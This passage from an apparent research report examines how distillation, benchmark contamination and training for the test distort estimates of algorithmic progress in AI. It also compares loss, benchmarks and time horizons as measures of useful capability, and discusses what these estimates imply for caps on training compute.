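Here p is the teacher's probability, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words. After "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life", and lower ones to "future", "story" and "world". The original sentence has only one word there, so the student learns more from BERT's probabilities than from the sentence.

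A developer without access to the teacher's probabilities can have the teacher write text and train the student on that. Strictly, this is training on synthetic data, but most people now call it distillation too. Text sampled from the teacher gives an unbiased estimate of those probabilities, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*. But the student is never trained to recover from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answers and the teacher score each token.

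### What the student's compute figure leaves out

A distilled model depends on three amounts of compute. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, add them up in a formula that simplifies to:

total compute = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they are trained on. The first term is the compute for training the student, the second for running the teacher on the student's data, and the third for training the teacher. Published figures usually include only the first term. Epoch AI's estimates, which Scher used, include pretraining and post-training but exclude the generation of synthetic data, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* acknowledges.

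Suppose a teacher took 10^25 FLOP to train, and a student matches its score after 10^24 FLOP of training. The apparent gain depends on how much of the teacher's training we charge to the student:

| Share of the teacher's training charged | Total compute (FLOP) | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10^24 | 10 |
| 1/100 (shared among 100 students) | 1.1 × 10^24 | 9.1 |
| 1/10 (shared among 10 students) | 2.0 × 10^24 | 5 |
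| All of it | 1.1 × 10^25 | 0.91 |

With the full charge, the developer has used more compute than it took to train the teacher alone.

The table leaves out the compute used to run the teacher, which can be large. If the teacher has 300 billion parameters, the student has 30 billion, and both train on 5.6 trillion tokens, calculating the teacher's probabilities for those tokens takes about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than three times the compute used to train the student, and including it lowers the gain from 10 to 2.3, even without counting the teacher's training. Having the same teacher write 4 billion tokens of worked solutions would take only about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is negligible.

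In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) suggest a rule for regulators under which developers count the compute for a teacher they train as part of a project, but not for an open model they download from someone else. They object that DeepSeek's reported cost of under $6 million for DeepSeek-V3 left out its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Under their rule, the student in the example would have a gain of 0.91 if its developer trained the teacher for the project, and 10 if the developer downloaded an open one.

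### DistilBERT and newer cases

DistilBERT, the best-known early example, is often said to keep 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute. The performance figure is sound, since DistilBERT scored 77.0 on GLUE, a set of nine language tests, and BERT scored 79.5. The compute figure seems to come from a comparison with a later model, RoBERTa. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT for about 90 hours on 8 GPUs, or 720 GPU-hours, and compared this with RoBERTa's day on 1,024 GPUs, of which it is 2.9%. They gave no figure for BERT. RoBERTa used much more training compute than BERT, so the reduction in compute relative to BERT, DistilBERT's actual teacher, was probably much smaller than the thirty- to fortyfold that Epoch AI's newsletter infers.

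DistilBERT's developers also started it with a copy of every second layer of BERT, so it inherited some of BERT's training directly. Starting from random values instead lowered the GLUE score by 3.7 points, while dropping the training on BERT's probabilities lowered it by 3.0.

More recent and better measurements come from Alibaba's Qwen3 team, as cited by Thinking Machines Lab. The team tried two ways of improving a model that scored 55% on AIME 2024, a math competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

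Thinking Machines Lab then tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter model. Raising its AIME score from 60% to 70% took about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, including the compute used to run the teacher. By extrapolation, training on text written by a teacher would have taken about 9 times as much compute if the text already existed, and 30 times as much if the developer had to generate it. Both comparisons are between two kinds of distillation, and neither includes the compute used to train the teacher.

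These savings are large for post-training but tiny compared with pretraining. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as the distillation run. In a study of algorithmic progress, such a run therefore raises the model's score while barely changing its recorded compute.

Some published ratios leave out even the student's pretraining compute. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scores 86% on AIME 2024, slightly above Qwen3-235B, which "required nearly 60,000 times more training compute". If Alibaba pretrained both Qwen models on 36 trillion tokens, the larger one, which uses 22 billion parameters per token, took about 2.8 times as much pretraining compute as the smaller one. Adding the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates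 for R1 to the smaller model's total would put it above the larger model's.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to estimate how much compute distillation typically saves. Distilling R1 into Qwen2.5 models saved several times the pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and orders of magnitude on a math test. Evidence from wider sets of benchmarks is thinner. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe, so a factor of six is an upper limit on the saving from distillation. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, and by more on narrow ones.

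The saving also depends on the student's size. R1 scores 79.8% on AIME. Its 32-billion-parameter student scores 72.6%, but the 1.5-billion-parameter one scores only 28.9%.

### Cheaper copies and better models

With an ordinary tenfold improvement in training efficiency, a developer can either match a 10^25 FLOP model using 10^24 FLOP, or use 10^25 FLOP to train a model that would previously have taken 10^26. Distillation allows only the first. If the best available teacher took 10^25 FLOP to train, there is no 10^26 FLOP model to learn from, so giving the student more compute mostly brings it closer to the existing teacher.

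Anson Ho argues in a note to Epoch AI's newsletter that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability, but does not raise the capability attainable with the compute already used for the best model. Multiplying a distilled model's compute by its apparent efficiency gain can therefore misstate its effective compute. Distillation speeds up catch-up progress but has little direct effect on frontier progress.

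Experiments by Busbridge and colleagues broadly support this. The researchers trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and measured their loss. When the teacher already existed, distillation beat ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, beyond which ordinary training did at least as well. When the teacher's training counted toward the compute used, ordinary training always gave the lower loss. Some students outperformed their teachers, so a teacher's performance isn't a strict ceiling. A stronger teacher could produce a worse student if the student was too weak to imitate it.

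The MMLU-Pro data show a similar split. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to their large training compute, although the compute needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold. That fall ends with Minitron 4B, a distilled model whose recorded compute is enough to train it on only about 100 billion tokens, very few for a modern model. The figure almost certainly leaves out the compute used to train the larger model that Minitron learned from.

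Distillation can still affect estimates of progress at the frontier. A leading company may train a very large teacher and then release a smaller student, as Meta did when it distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from Behemoth. Ho and colleagues think OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. If so, the compute figure for a model that set a capability record omits the compute used to train its teacher.

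### Whether to include distilled models

Ho and colleagues (2025) exclude distilled models because they want to know how capability depends on the compute in a model's final training run. A distilled model's score also depends on the compute used to train its teacher, so including distilled models would distort that relationship.

Scher considers this exclusion unprincipled for a study of catch-up progress, because later developers can use earlier models and by default will. If the question is how soon a small group could train a model with a given dangerous capability, a teacher the group can download is free. Scher acknowledges that access varies, since companies can restrict who uses their models. Epoch AI likewise notes that frontier companies could keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers.

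Estimates of catch-up progress should include distilled models when the developers trying to catch up can use the teacher models. Estimates of frontier progress should exclude distilled models or add the teachers' compute to theirs, because a developer at the frontier has no better model to distill from.

Including distilled models made little difference in the one study that estimated progress both with and without them. It lowered Ho and colleagues' central estimate from about 6-fold to 5-fold a year. This is weak evidence about catch-up, because the estimate follows the most capable models, and distilled models are usually weaker, cheaper versions of those. Their other measure follows the models with the best recipes, so efficient distilled models should influence it more. Including them raised that rate only from 8-fold to 9-fold a year when the measure was calibrated with the first Llama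 family. The rate stayed at 4-fold with Llama 2 and 30-fold with Llama 3.1.

However, nobody can cleanly separate distilled models from the rest. Developers often don't disclose distillation, so some of the models that Ho and colleagues kept were probably distilled. There is also no obvious amount of synthetic data that makes a model count as distilled. For phi-4, a Microsoft model, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, which is unusually high.

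The problem has probably grown. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 as recent models trained with on-policy distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens this way, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into the Qwen2.5 models.

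### How much of the gap distillation explains

Distillation raises a measured rate of progress only if later models benefit from it more than earlier ones. If distillation cut the training compute of every model in a sample fivefold, the yearly rate would not change. But the first model to reach a score has no equally capable teacher, while later models do. An estimate based on how much less compute later models need to reach the same score can therefore include the whole saving from distillation.

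Suppose other improvements reduce the compute needed threefold a year, and distillation adds a single threefold saving during the period Scher's record covers. The record for a score of 40 covers less than eight months, so the single saving is equivalent to 5.6-fold a year. The combined rate is then about 17-fold a year, the same as Scher measured. The record for a score of 20 covers 28 months, so the combined rate would be only 4.8-fold a year, compared with a measured 8.6-fold. Even a fivefold saving from distillation would raise the combined rate to only 6-fold a year.

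Distillation could therefore explain some of the fast rates, but nobody has established which of the record-setting models had teachers, or how much compute the teachers saved. Distillation also can't sustain such rates by itself. To raise annual progress from threefold to 16-fold, it would have to cut the compute needed by a further factor of 5.3 every year, and to reach 60-fold, by a further factor of 20. Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving is for the total, not for each year.

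Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew were distilled from both their perplexity study and their benchmark study, so known distillation can't explain why their estimates from the two differ. Undisclosed distillation could still have raised the benchmark-based rate, since it was probably more common among the newer models in that study.

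## Contamination and training for the test

A newer model can look more efficient than it is if its benchmark score overstates its ability. This overstatement has four causes, which affect estimates of progress differently, although people often call all of them "contamination".

Strictly, contamination means that the training data contains test questions or close copies of them. It breaks an accepted rule of testing, unlike the other practices described here. A developer might train a model to practise the test task, using 100,000 multiple-choice questions that are not from the test, and so make it better at multiple-choice exams. Developers also choose training recipes by benchmark score, for example by training small models on several mixtures of data and using the highest-scoring mixture for the large model. Finally, whoever compiles an index of benchmarks may favour those on which recent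 models do well.

### How inflated scores look like saved compute

On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, an inflated score has the same effect as a better recipe. If k is again the amount that capability rises with ln(compute), then:

measured yearly factor = true yearly factor × exp(yearly growth of inflation / k)

Inflated capability estimates steepen the trend only if the inflation grows with release date. If every model's estimate is 0.3 units too high, the inflation cancels. With the central k of 0.168, inflating a model's estimate by 0.1 units makes it appear to have needed 1.8 times less compute to reach its capability, or 2.3 times less with the Llama 3.1 value of 0.12.

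The table shows how fast inflation would have to grow, in capability units a year, to make a true rate of 3 look like the faster benchmark-based rates.

| Measured yearly factor | Growth of inflation if k = 0.168 | Growth of inflation if k = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Leading models' measured growth is 0.55 units a year. With the central value of k, inflation would have to account for about half of that growth to explain a rate of 16, and nearly all of it to explain a rate of 60.

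On a benchmark with a slope of 3, a capability increase of 0.1 units raises the score by about 7 points near the middle of the scale. But if only one of ten similar benchmarks is inflated by 7 points, the model's estimated capability rises by only about 0.01 units, which looks like a 6% saving in compute.

Each cause of inflation can grow over time. A test can't be in training data collected before the test existed, so contamination tends to affect later models more. Inflation from practice grows as developers adopt it, then levels off. Choosing recipes by score inflates results more when a developer tries more recipes. If 20 data mixtures are equally good and each score has a standard error of one point, the highest-scoring one will look about 1.9 points better than average. Most of that lucky gain disappears in the final model, but any real fit between the winning mixture and the tests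 remains.

Ho and colleagues looked for inflation by comparing nine benchmarks on which major developers had reported their own models' scores with ten on which they had not, all released since 2024. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. A gap of that size would look like a twofold saving in compute, or 1.4-fold a year if it built up over two years. Correcting for it would reduce a measured rate of 6-fold a year to about 4-fold. The difference could easily be due to chance, with p-values from 0.1 to 0.37. The comparison also doesn't show whether the gap was larger for newer models, and it would miss any practice that raised scores equally on both groups.

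### Equal practice for every model

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) measured the effect of practice more directly. It compared 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters from before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to report adding instruction data to pretraining, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 later chose their data mixtures through extensive benchmark testing. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

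The team then fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material and retested them. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 math problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead disappeared on both tests. The GSM8K estimate has a standard error of about 3 points, so several points of the original 19-point lead could remain.

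The team also compared the best scores at each amount of compute before and after November 2023. When all the models were given equal practice, the area between the two curves shrank sixfold. If the gap shrank evenly across scores, an apparent tenfold saving in compute would become about 1.5-fold.

Memorised test questions don't explain these results well. Researchers usually score ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models had no significant lead in this format, but they had a large one when the team listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when the team switched it to the continuation format. The questions were the same in both formats, so a model that had memorised them should have had an advantage in both.

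The lead was more durable on some harder tests.

| Benchmark | Share of the newer models' lead that practice removed | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | All | None |
| GSM8K | All | None |
| GPQA | Nearly all | At most 0.2 points |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | Nearly all | At most 0.2 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40% | 1.5 points, not significant |
| MATH Level 5 | 33% | More than 1 point |
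| MMLU-Pro | 19% | 2.4 points |

The practice material may have been a poor match for MMLU-Pro, because most of the practice questions had four options and MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When the team removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, the remaining lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

Mertens and colleagues based their estimates on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5, where most of the lead remained. If practice accounted for the same shares of the gains they measured, their yearly rates would fall from 3.5 to about 2.8 on MMLU-Pro and from 4.5 to about 2.7 on MATH Level 5. The correction is rough because the two teams studied different models. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b is more vulnerable to the effects of practice because it relies on MMLU.

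### Whether practice counts as progress

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the MMLU practice material for three passes takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than 0.01% of the compute Meta used to pretrain Llama 2 7B. By the usual definition of algorithmic progress, the resulting gain is real progress if the score itself is the goal, but it is misleading if the score is meant to measure general knowledge or reasoning, because a little extra training would have given the older model the same score.

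Training for the test, like the switch to reasoning models, raises the measured rate of progress only while it is spreading, but developers may later start training for another kind of test.

Equal scores after equal practice on the test task don't prove that training recipes stopped improving, either. Developers trained many of the newer models on far more data than is optimal for their size, to make them cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B with similar training compute, but without other improvements, a model that small should have needed more compute to do so.

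Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, extended the method to reasoning models. They trained each model with reinforcement learning on one solved example, then on the benchmark's questions without the answers, where they rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often. Before this training, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning beat the base model by an average of 27 points on math tests. Afterwards the gap almost vanished, although a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead. In a separate check, models did about as well on questions left out of the training, so they had not only learned the specific test questions.

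Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity with the task. But reinforcement learning on math problems also trains reasoning, so the base model may have learned the same skill as the fine-tuned versions. The experiment shows that the gain is easy to get, but it doesn't show that the gain is an artefact.

### Rewritten and renewed tests

Another way to detect inflation is to write new questions and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 of the new problems, compared with 4.1 of the old ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets. Harder problems are therefore unlikely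 to explain lower scores on GSM1k.

More recent studies cover other subjects. *BenchChecker* (2026) estimates how much lower scores on bug-fixing benchmarks would be without contamination. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compares models' scores on all its medical cases with those on cases that appeared after their training data ends. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares scores on 89 coding tasks with scores on modified versions of them.

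| Study | Models | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Worst cases, with Phi and Mistral consistently affected | Up to 8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Leading models up to mid-2024 | Little or none |
| *BenchChecker* | 2023 models on SWE-bench Verified | 42.5% |
| *BenchChecker* | 2025 models on SWE-bench Verified | 5.2% |
| *LiveMedBench* | 38 models, of which 32 did worse | At most 3.99% (Kimi-K2) |
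| *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* | Recent models in 2026 | 13.3 and 15.8 points |

The medical result is hard to interpret, since a model may do worse on new cases just because its medical knowledge is out of date.

The two coding studies report opposite trends in contamination. *BenchChecker* suggests that contamination inflated the scores of 2023 models more than those of 2025 models, in which case correcting for it would make measured progress faster. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that contamination is getting worse. Kimi-K3.1-Pro appeared to state rules from hidden tests on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for the earlier Kimi-K3. Some base models could also reproduce whole benchmark questions and their reference answers. Both findings could be right, since they cover different years. The main benchmark-based estimates of algorithmic progress use models up to 2025, so a surge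 of contamination in 2026 can't have raised them.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites evidence that contamination has increased over time, including an audit that found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU for Llama 2. But finding a question in the training data doesn't show how much it raised the score. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) examines a series of 4-billion-parameter models, each trained on web text up to a different year. If leaked questions mattered much, scores on each benchmark should have risen once the training text ran past its release, but they did not on ARC, PIQA or MMLU. About 2 to 3% of test items shared some wording with a sample of the web text, mostly with source pages rather than answer keys. These results are good evidence about ordinary web pages, but not about material that developers add deliberately.

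Testing a model on new questions in the style of an old test can also understate how much contamination inflated its original score. Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found that the training data for the Olmo models contained reworded versions of 76% of the CodeForces test problems and of every problem in the coding test MBPP. In their experiments, fine-tuning on such rewordings at realistic rates of contamination raised scores on other questions from the same benchmark by 10 to 11 points, though the effect varied between benchmarks. Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve. A model trained this way would probably also do well on a close imitation of the test.

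Inflated scores can bias catch-up estimates even if inflation doesn't grow over time, because models with inflated scores, like those with underestimated compute, are more likely to set records for least compute. In the GSM1k results, inflation varied mainly between families of models, so it might cancel in an average across the field, but catch-up estimates depend on the record-setters. If half of all models have scores inflated as much as doubling their compute would raise them, later record-setters will usually come from that half, while the first model to reach the score may not. The estimate could then overstate progress by up to a factor of two.

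### Old models on new benchmarks

Some of the ten benchmarks in Scher's index require a model to use tools as an agent, and Scher acknowledges that hardly anyone was training models for such tasks two years earlier. Suppose an old model scores 5% on two of these benchmarks but would have scored 35% after some training on such tasks. Its index score is then 6 points lower than it could have been, which is more than the 5-point step between Scher's thresholds. The old model may therefore miss a threshold, and the record would then start with a larger model and appear to fall faster.

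An unfamiliar format can greatly affect a model's score. On a test of clinical diagnosis, Wang and Heckel's method raised a model from a low score to an accuracy comparable to that of human doctors.

Scher argues in defence that the tasks people care about also change. Few users now need a model to work out which noun a pronoun refers to, and many want one that can use software. An index that changes with demand is useful for predicting how much compute developers will need to train a model that is good at next year's tasks. Scher accepts that this is a different question from how much compute they will need to match today's models on a fixed set of abilities. Only the second question fits the usual definition of algorithmic progress, which holds abilities fixed.

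Leaving out the oldest models doesn't remove the fast rates. When Scher used only models from July 2024 onwards, the median was still about 17 a year and the weighted mean rose to about 70. But training for agentic tasks was probably still spreading after that date, so some of the bias could remain.

Rohin Shah suspected that developers tune later models for benchmarks, but thought growing contamination was probably not a big factor. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho guesses that such tuning should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise to some extent. Ho adds that Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a well-known forecast of AI timelines, lowered an estimate of software progress partly for this reason.

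### Leaked text and home advantage in perplexity records

Perplexity records have a similar problem. The Wikipedia articles in WikiText's test set have been public for years, so a model trained on web text may have seen them. OpenAI left Wikipedia out of GPT-2's training data to avoid such overlap, but many later developers included it.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) measures how well models compress Wikipedia text from different months, which is equivalent to measuring their loss. Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2 did about equally well on text from October 2017 to January 2020, which falls within both models' training periods. LLaMA did much worse on newer text, while Llama 2 held steady until September 2022, when its own training data ended. Memorisation could explain this pattern, but so could events that the models had never read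 about.

Many models in the perplexity records, especially the early ones, trained only on the benchmark's own training split. For WikiText-103, that split is about 100 million tokens of articles with the same source and formatting as the test. Training on it is legitimate, but it gives a model the same kind of advantage as practice on a test task, and a general-purpose model trained on web text gets much less of that advantage. As developers moved to web text, practice for perplexity tests became rarer, while practice for exam-style benchmarks became more common. These changes would make loss-based rates too low and benchmark-based rates too high, which matches the direction of the gap. Leaked test articles would instead raise the loss-based rate, and nobody seems to have measured the net effect.

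Such errors affect the perplexity estimate less because its record covers eleven years. A year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so a 10% error that built up over the whole record would shift a threefold yearly rate only to about 2.7 or 3.3. Most benchmark studies with high rates cover three years or less, so inflation of the same size distorts their estimates much more.

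## Which estimate tracks useful capability

Even an exact estimate of algorithmic progress is only as useful as the performance measure behind it. Useful capability here means the range of tasks a model does well enough to be worth using, which depends on the user. A software company wants working code at a reasonable price, while a regulator may care about one dangerous skill, whatever it costs to use.

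Which estimate tracks useful capability also depends on how tasks combine. Suppose a research job consists of writing code and deciding which results matter, and each part needs a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. A year later, better training recipes have cut the compute needed for coding 30-fold and for judgement twofold. A coding benchmark would show 30-fold progress, but a model that can do the whole job still needs 5 × 10^23 FLOP, so progress on the job is only twofold. If a person does the judging, the model only has to write code, and the compute needed to train it falls 30-fold.

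### Loss as a measure of usefulness

The main attraction of loss is its breadth. The WikiText-103 test set contains about 245,000 tokens, and predicting them draws on grammar, names, dates and facts about many subjects. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. Loss also falls smoothly, and developers have little reason to train for it, because customers don't choose models by their loss. When models share their training data, loss predicts task scores fairly well.

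Forethought argues that "No one actually cares about pretraining loss for its own sake". Loss gives every token the same weight, though some matter far more than others. Suppose one token in a 500-token medical answer is the dose. Raising the probability of the correct dose from 10% to 90% lowers the loss on that token by 2.2 but the average loss over the answer by only 0.0044. Slightly better predictions of punctuation could lower the average by the same amount.

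Pretraining loss also doesn't measure gains from post-training. Forethought thinks reasoning combined with reinforcement learning on checkable problems has probably produced the largest leap in AI performance of the last few years. A loss-based rate can therefore be a good estimate of progress in pretraining but underestimate progress in the models people use.

### Benchmarks as a measure of usefulness

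Benchmark scores measure finished models, including the effects of post-training, and many benchmarks resemble tasks people want done. However, Ho and colleagues warn that benchmarks often lack realism and that their own set of 38 probably leans towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. Testers also often use different prompts, tools and amounts of inference compute than commercial products do. Inflated scores are also a problem, especially over short periods.

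A single index can hide differences that matter to users. Claude models do better on a software benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on a test that uses images. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Epoch AI's index and led on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering benchmarks.

A more basic objection is that capability has no natural unit. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that benchmarks can roughly rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. This matters less for algorithmic progress than for most claims about AI. A threshold study only requires identifying which models are at least as good as a given one, so squaring every score would not change the result. But converting capability growth into compute requires assuming that a tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability at every level.

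Recent progress casts doubt on that assumption. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Ho and colleagues measured growth of 0.69 units a year after April 2024. If that rate doubled while training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, their equation would imply algorithmic progress of about 800-fold a year. A 1.3-fold speed-up, the low end of METR's interval, would still imply 46-fold.

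The most likely explanation is that the conversion no longer works. It relies on a slope measured on much weaker Llama models, and newer models use a lot of post-training and inference compute that the equation leaves out. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Time horizons as an outside check

METR introduced its time horizon because "the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear" (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Ho and colleagues used the time horizon to check their capability index. They fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest, where the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm (R² = 0.85).

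Single benchmarks usually did worse. GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified tests software skills, as METR does, but its R² was negative, which means its predictions were worse than using the average horizon for every model. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models.

The fitted formula is:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

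It gives a horizon of just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5. This is decent evidence that combining benchmarks gives a better measure than most single benchmarks do. It is weaker evidence about usefulness, because METR's task suite is also a benchmark. Capability scores and time horizons have also both risen over the years, so they would correlate somewhat even if they measured quite different skills.

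METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. METR scores each task on 16 kinds of "messiness", and Tadepalli reports an average score of 3.2, with no task above 8. The median completion time was about 24 minutes for the 96 longer tasks that people completed under timed conditions, compared with four hours for GDPval, a collection of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the common reading of METR's trend as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

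### Why measurement is getting harder

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year. In the equation that Whitfill and colleagues used, this would imply algorithmic progress of roughly 40-fold a year, if training compute still grew 4.5-fold a year and had the same effect as in 2024. Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold a year, assuming a doubling time of about 7 months.

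The trend in time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in human completion times to METR's analysis. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon equally doesn't affect the growth rate. Even so, a 10% change in the doubling time would move Whitfill and colleagues' figure of 3.5 to as low as 2.8 or as high as 4.8.

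New models' time horizons are the hardest to estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model had nearly saturated the tasks METR then used. On Whitfill and colleagues' slope, the upper end corresponds to about 270 times as much effective compute as the lower end.

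METR has since added longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars.

### Checkable tasks and open-ended work

METR's November report also covers tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

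Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks is growing. Reinforcement learning is one likely reason, since it works best when a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. But Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on hard-to-score tasks as well, so the gap can widen while models get better at both.

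The fast estimates of algorithmic progress rely heavily on checkable tasks. They may be right about coding and mathematics but much too high for work that depends on judgement. Showing that would require a record of how much training compute models needed in different years to do the same open-ended work.

Trials in real workplaces test usefulness more directly. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced developers work on 246 real issues in their own open-source projects, and allowed AI tools on a random subset. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. This shows that good benchmark scores don't guarantee faster work, but the tools were from early 2025 and are now obsolete. METR later ran a similar study with 57 developers. Tadepalli doesn't use it because, by METR's account, developers were selective about which tasks they submitted and their time reports were unreliable.

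Even a clean trial wouldn't give a rate of algorithmic progress, because it would measure what a tool does for its users, not how much compute a developer needs to train the model behind it. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to repeat the trial with models from different years whose training compute is known.

### Matching the rate to the question

No single estimate suits every purpose.

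| Question | Rate needed | A central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How soon can other developers reproduce a known capability? | Catch-up progress | 20-fold a year |
| How fast would leading models improve if compute stopped growing? | Frontier progress | 6-fold a year |
| How quickly will a given result become cheaper for users? | Fall in the price of that result | 13-fold a year |

The first figure is Scher's overall guess, the second comes from the index of 38 benchmarks, and the third is Roodman's estimate from prices.

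The frontier rate is easier to use when converted back into capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that better recipes alone would add about 0.3 units of capability a year at fixed training compute (range 0.1 to 0.5). By their formula, time horizons would then roughly triple each year (range 1.4-fold to 6-fold). With compute also growing, they measured a gain of 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to 7.6-fold annual growth in time horizons.

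Forethought gives reasons why progress at fixed compute could be slower or faster than in the past. Some improvements are easy to notice only in large training runs, so researchers might find fewer of them if runs stopped growing. But today's runs are already much larger than past runs, which may make new improvements possible.

### Caps on training compute

Some proposals for slowing AI development would ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes two ways algorithmic progress would undermine such a ban. Developers could train dangerous models below the cap, so governments would have to keep lowering it. Eventually, developers could train such models on small clusters that nobody monitors, or in the extreme case on a single consumer graphics chip.

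Barnett cites a range of 3- to 60-fold progress a year. The table applies rates in that range to a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the level in one proposed international agreement.

| Yearly rate | Cap needed after three years (FLOP) | Years until a thousandth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^21 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 1.7 |

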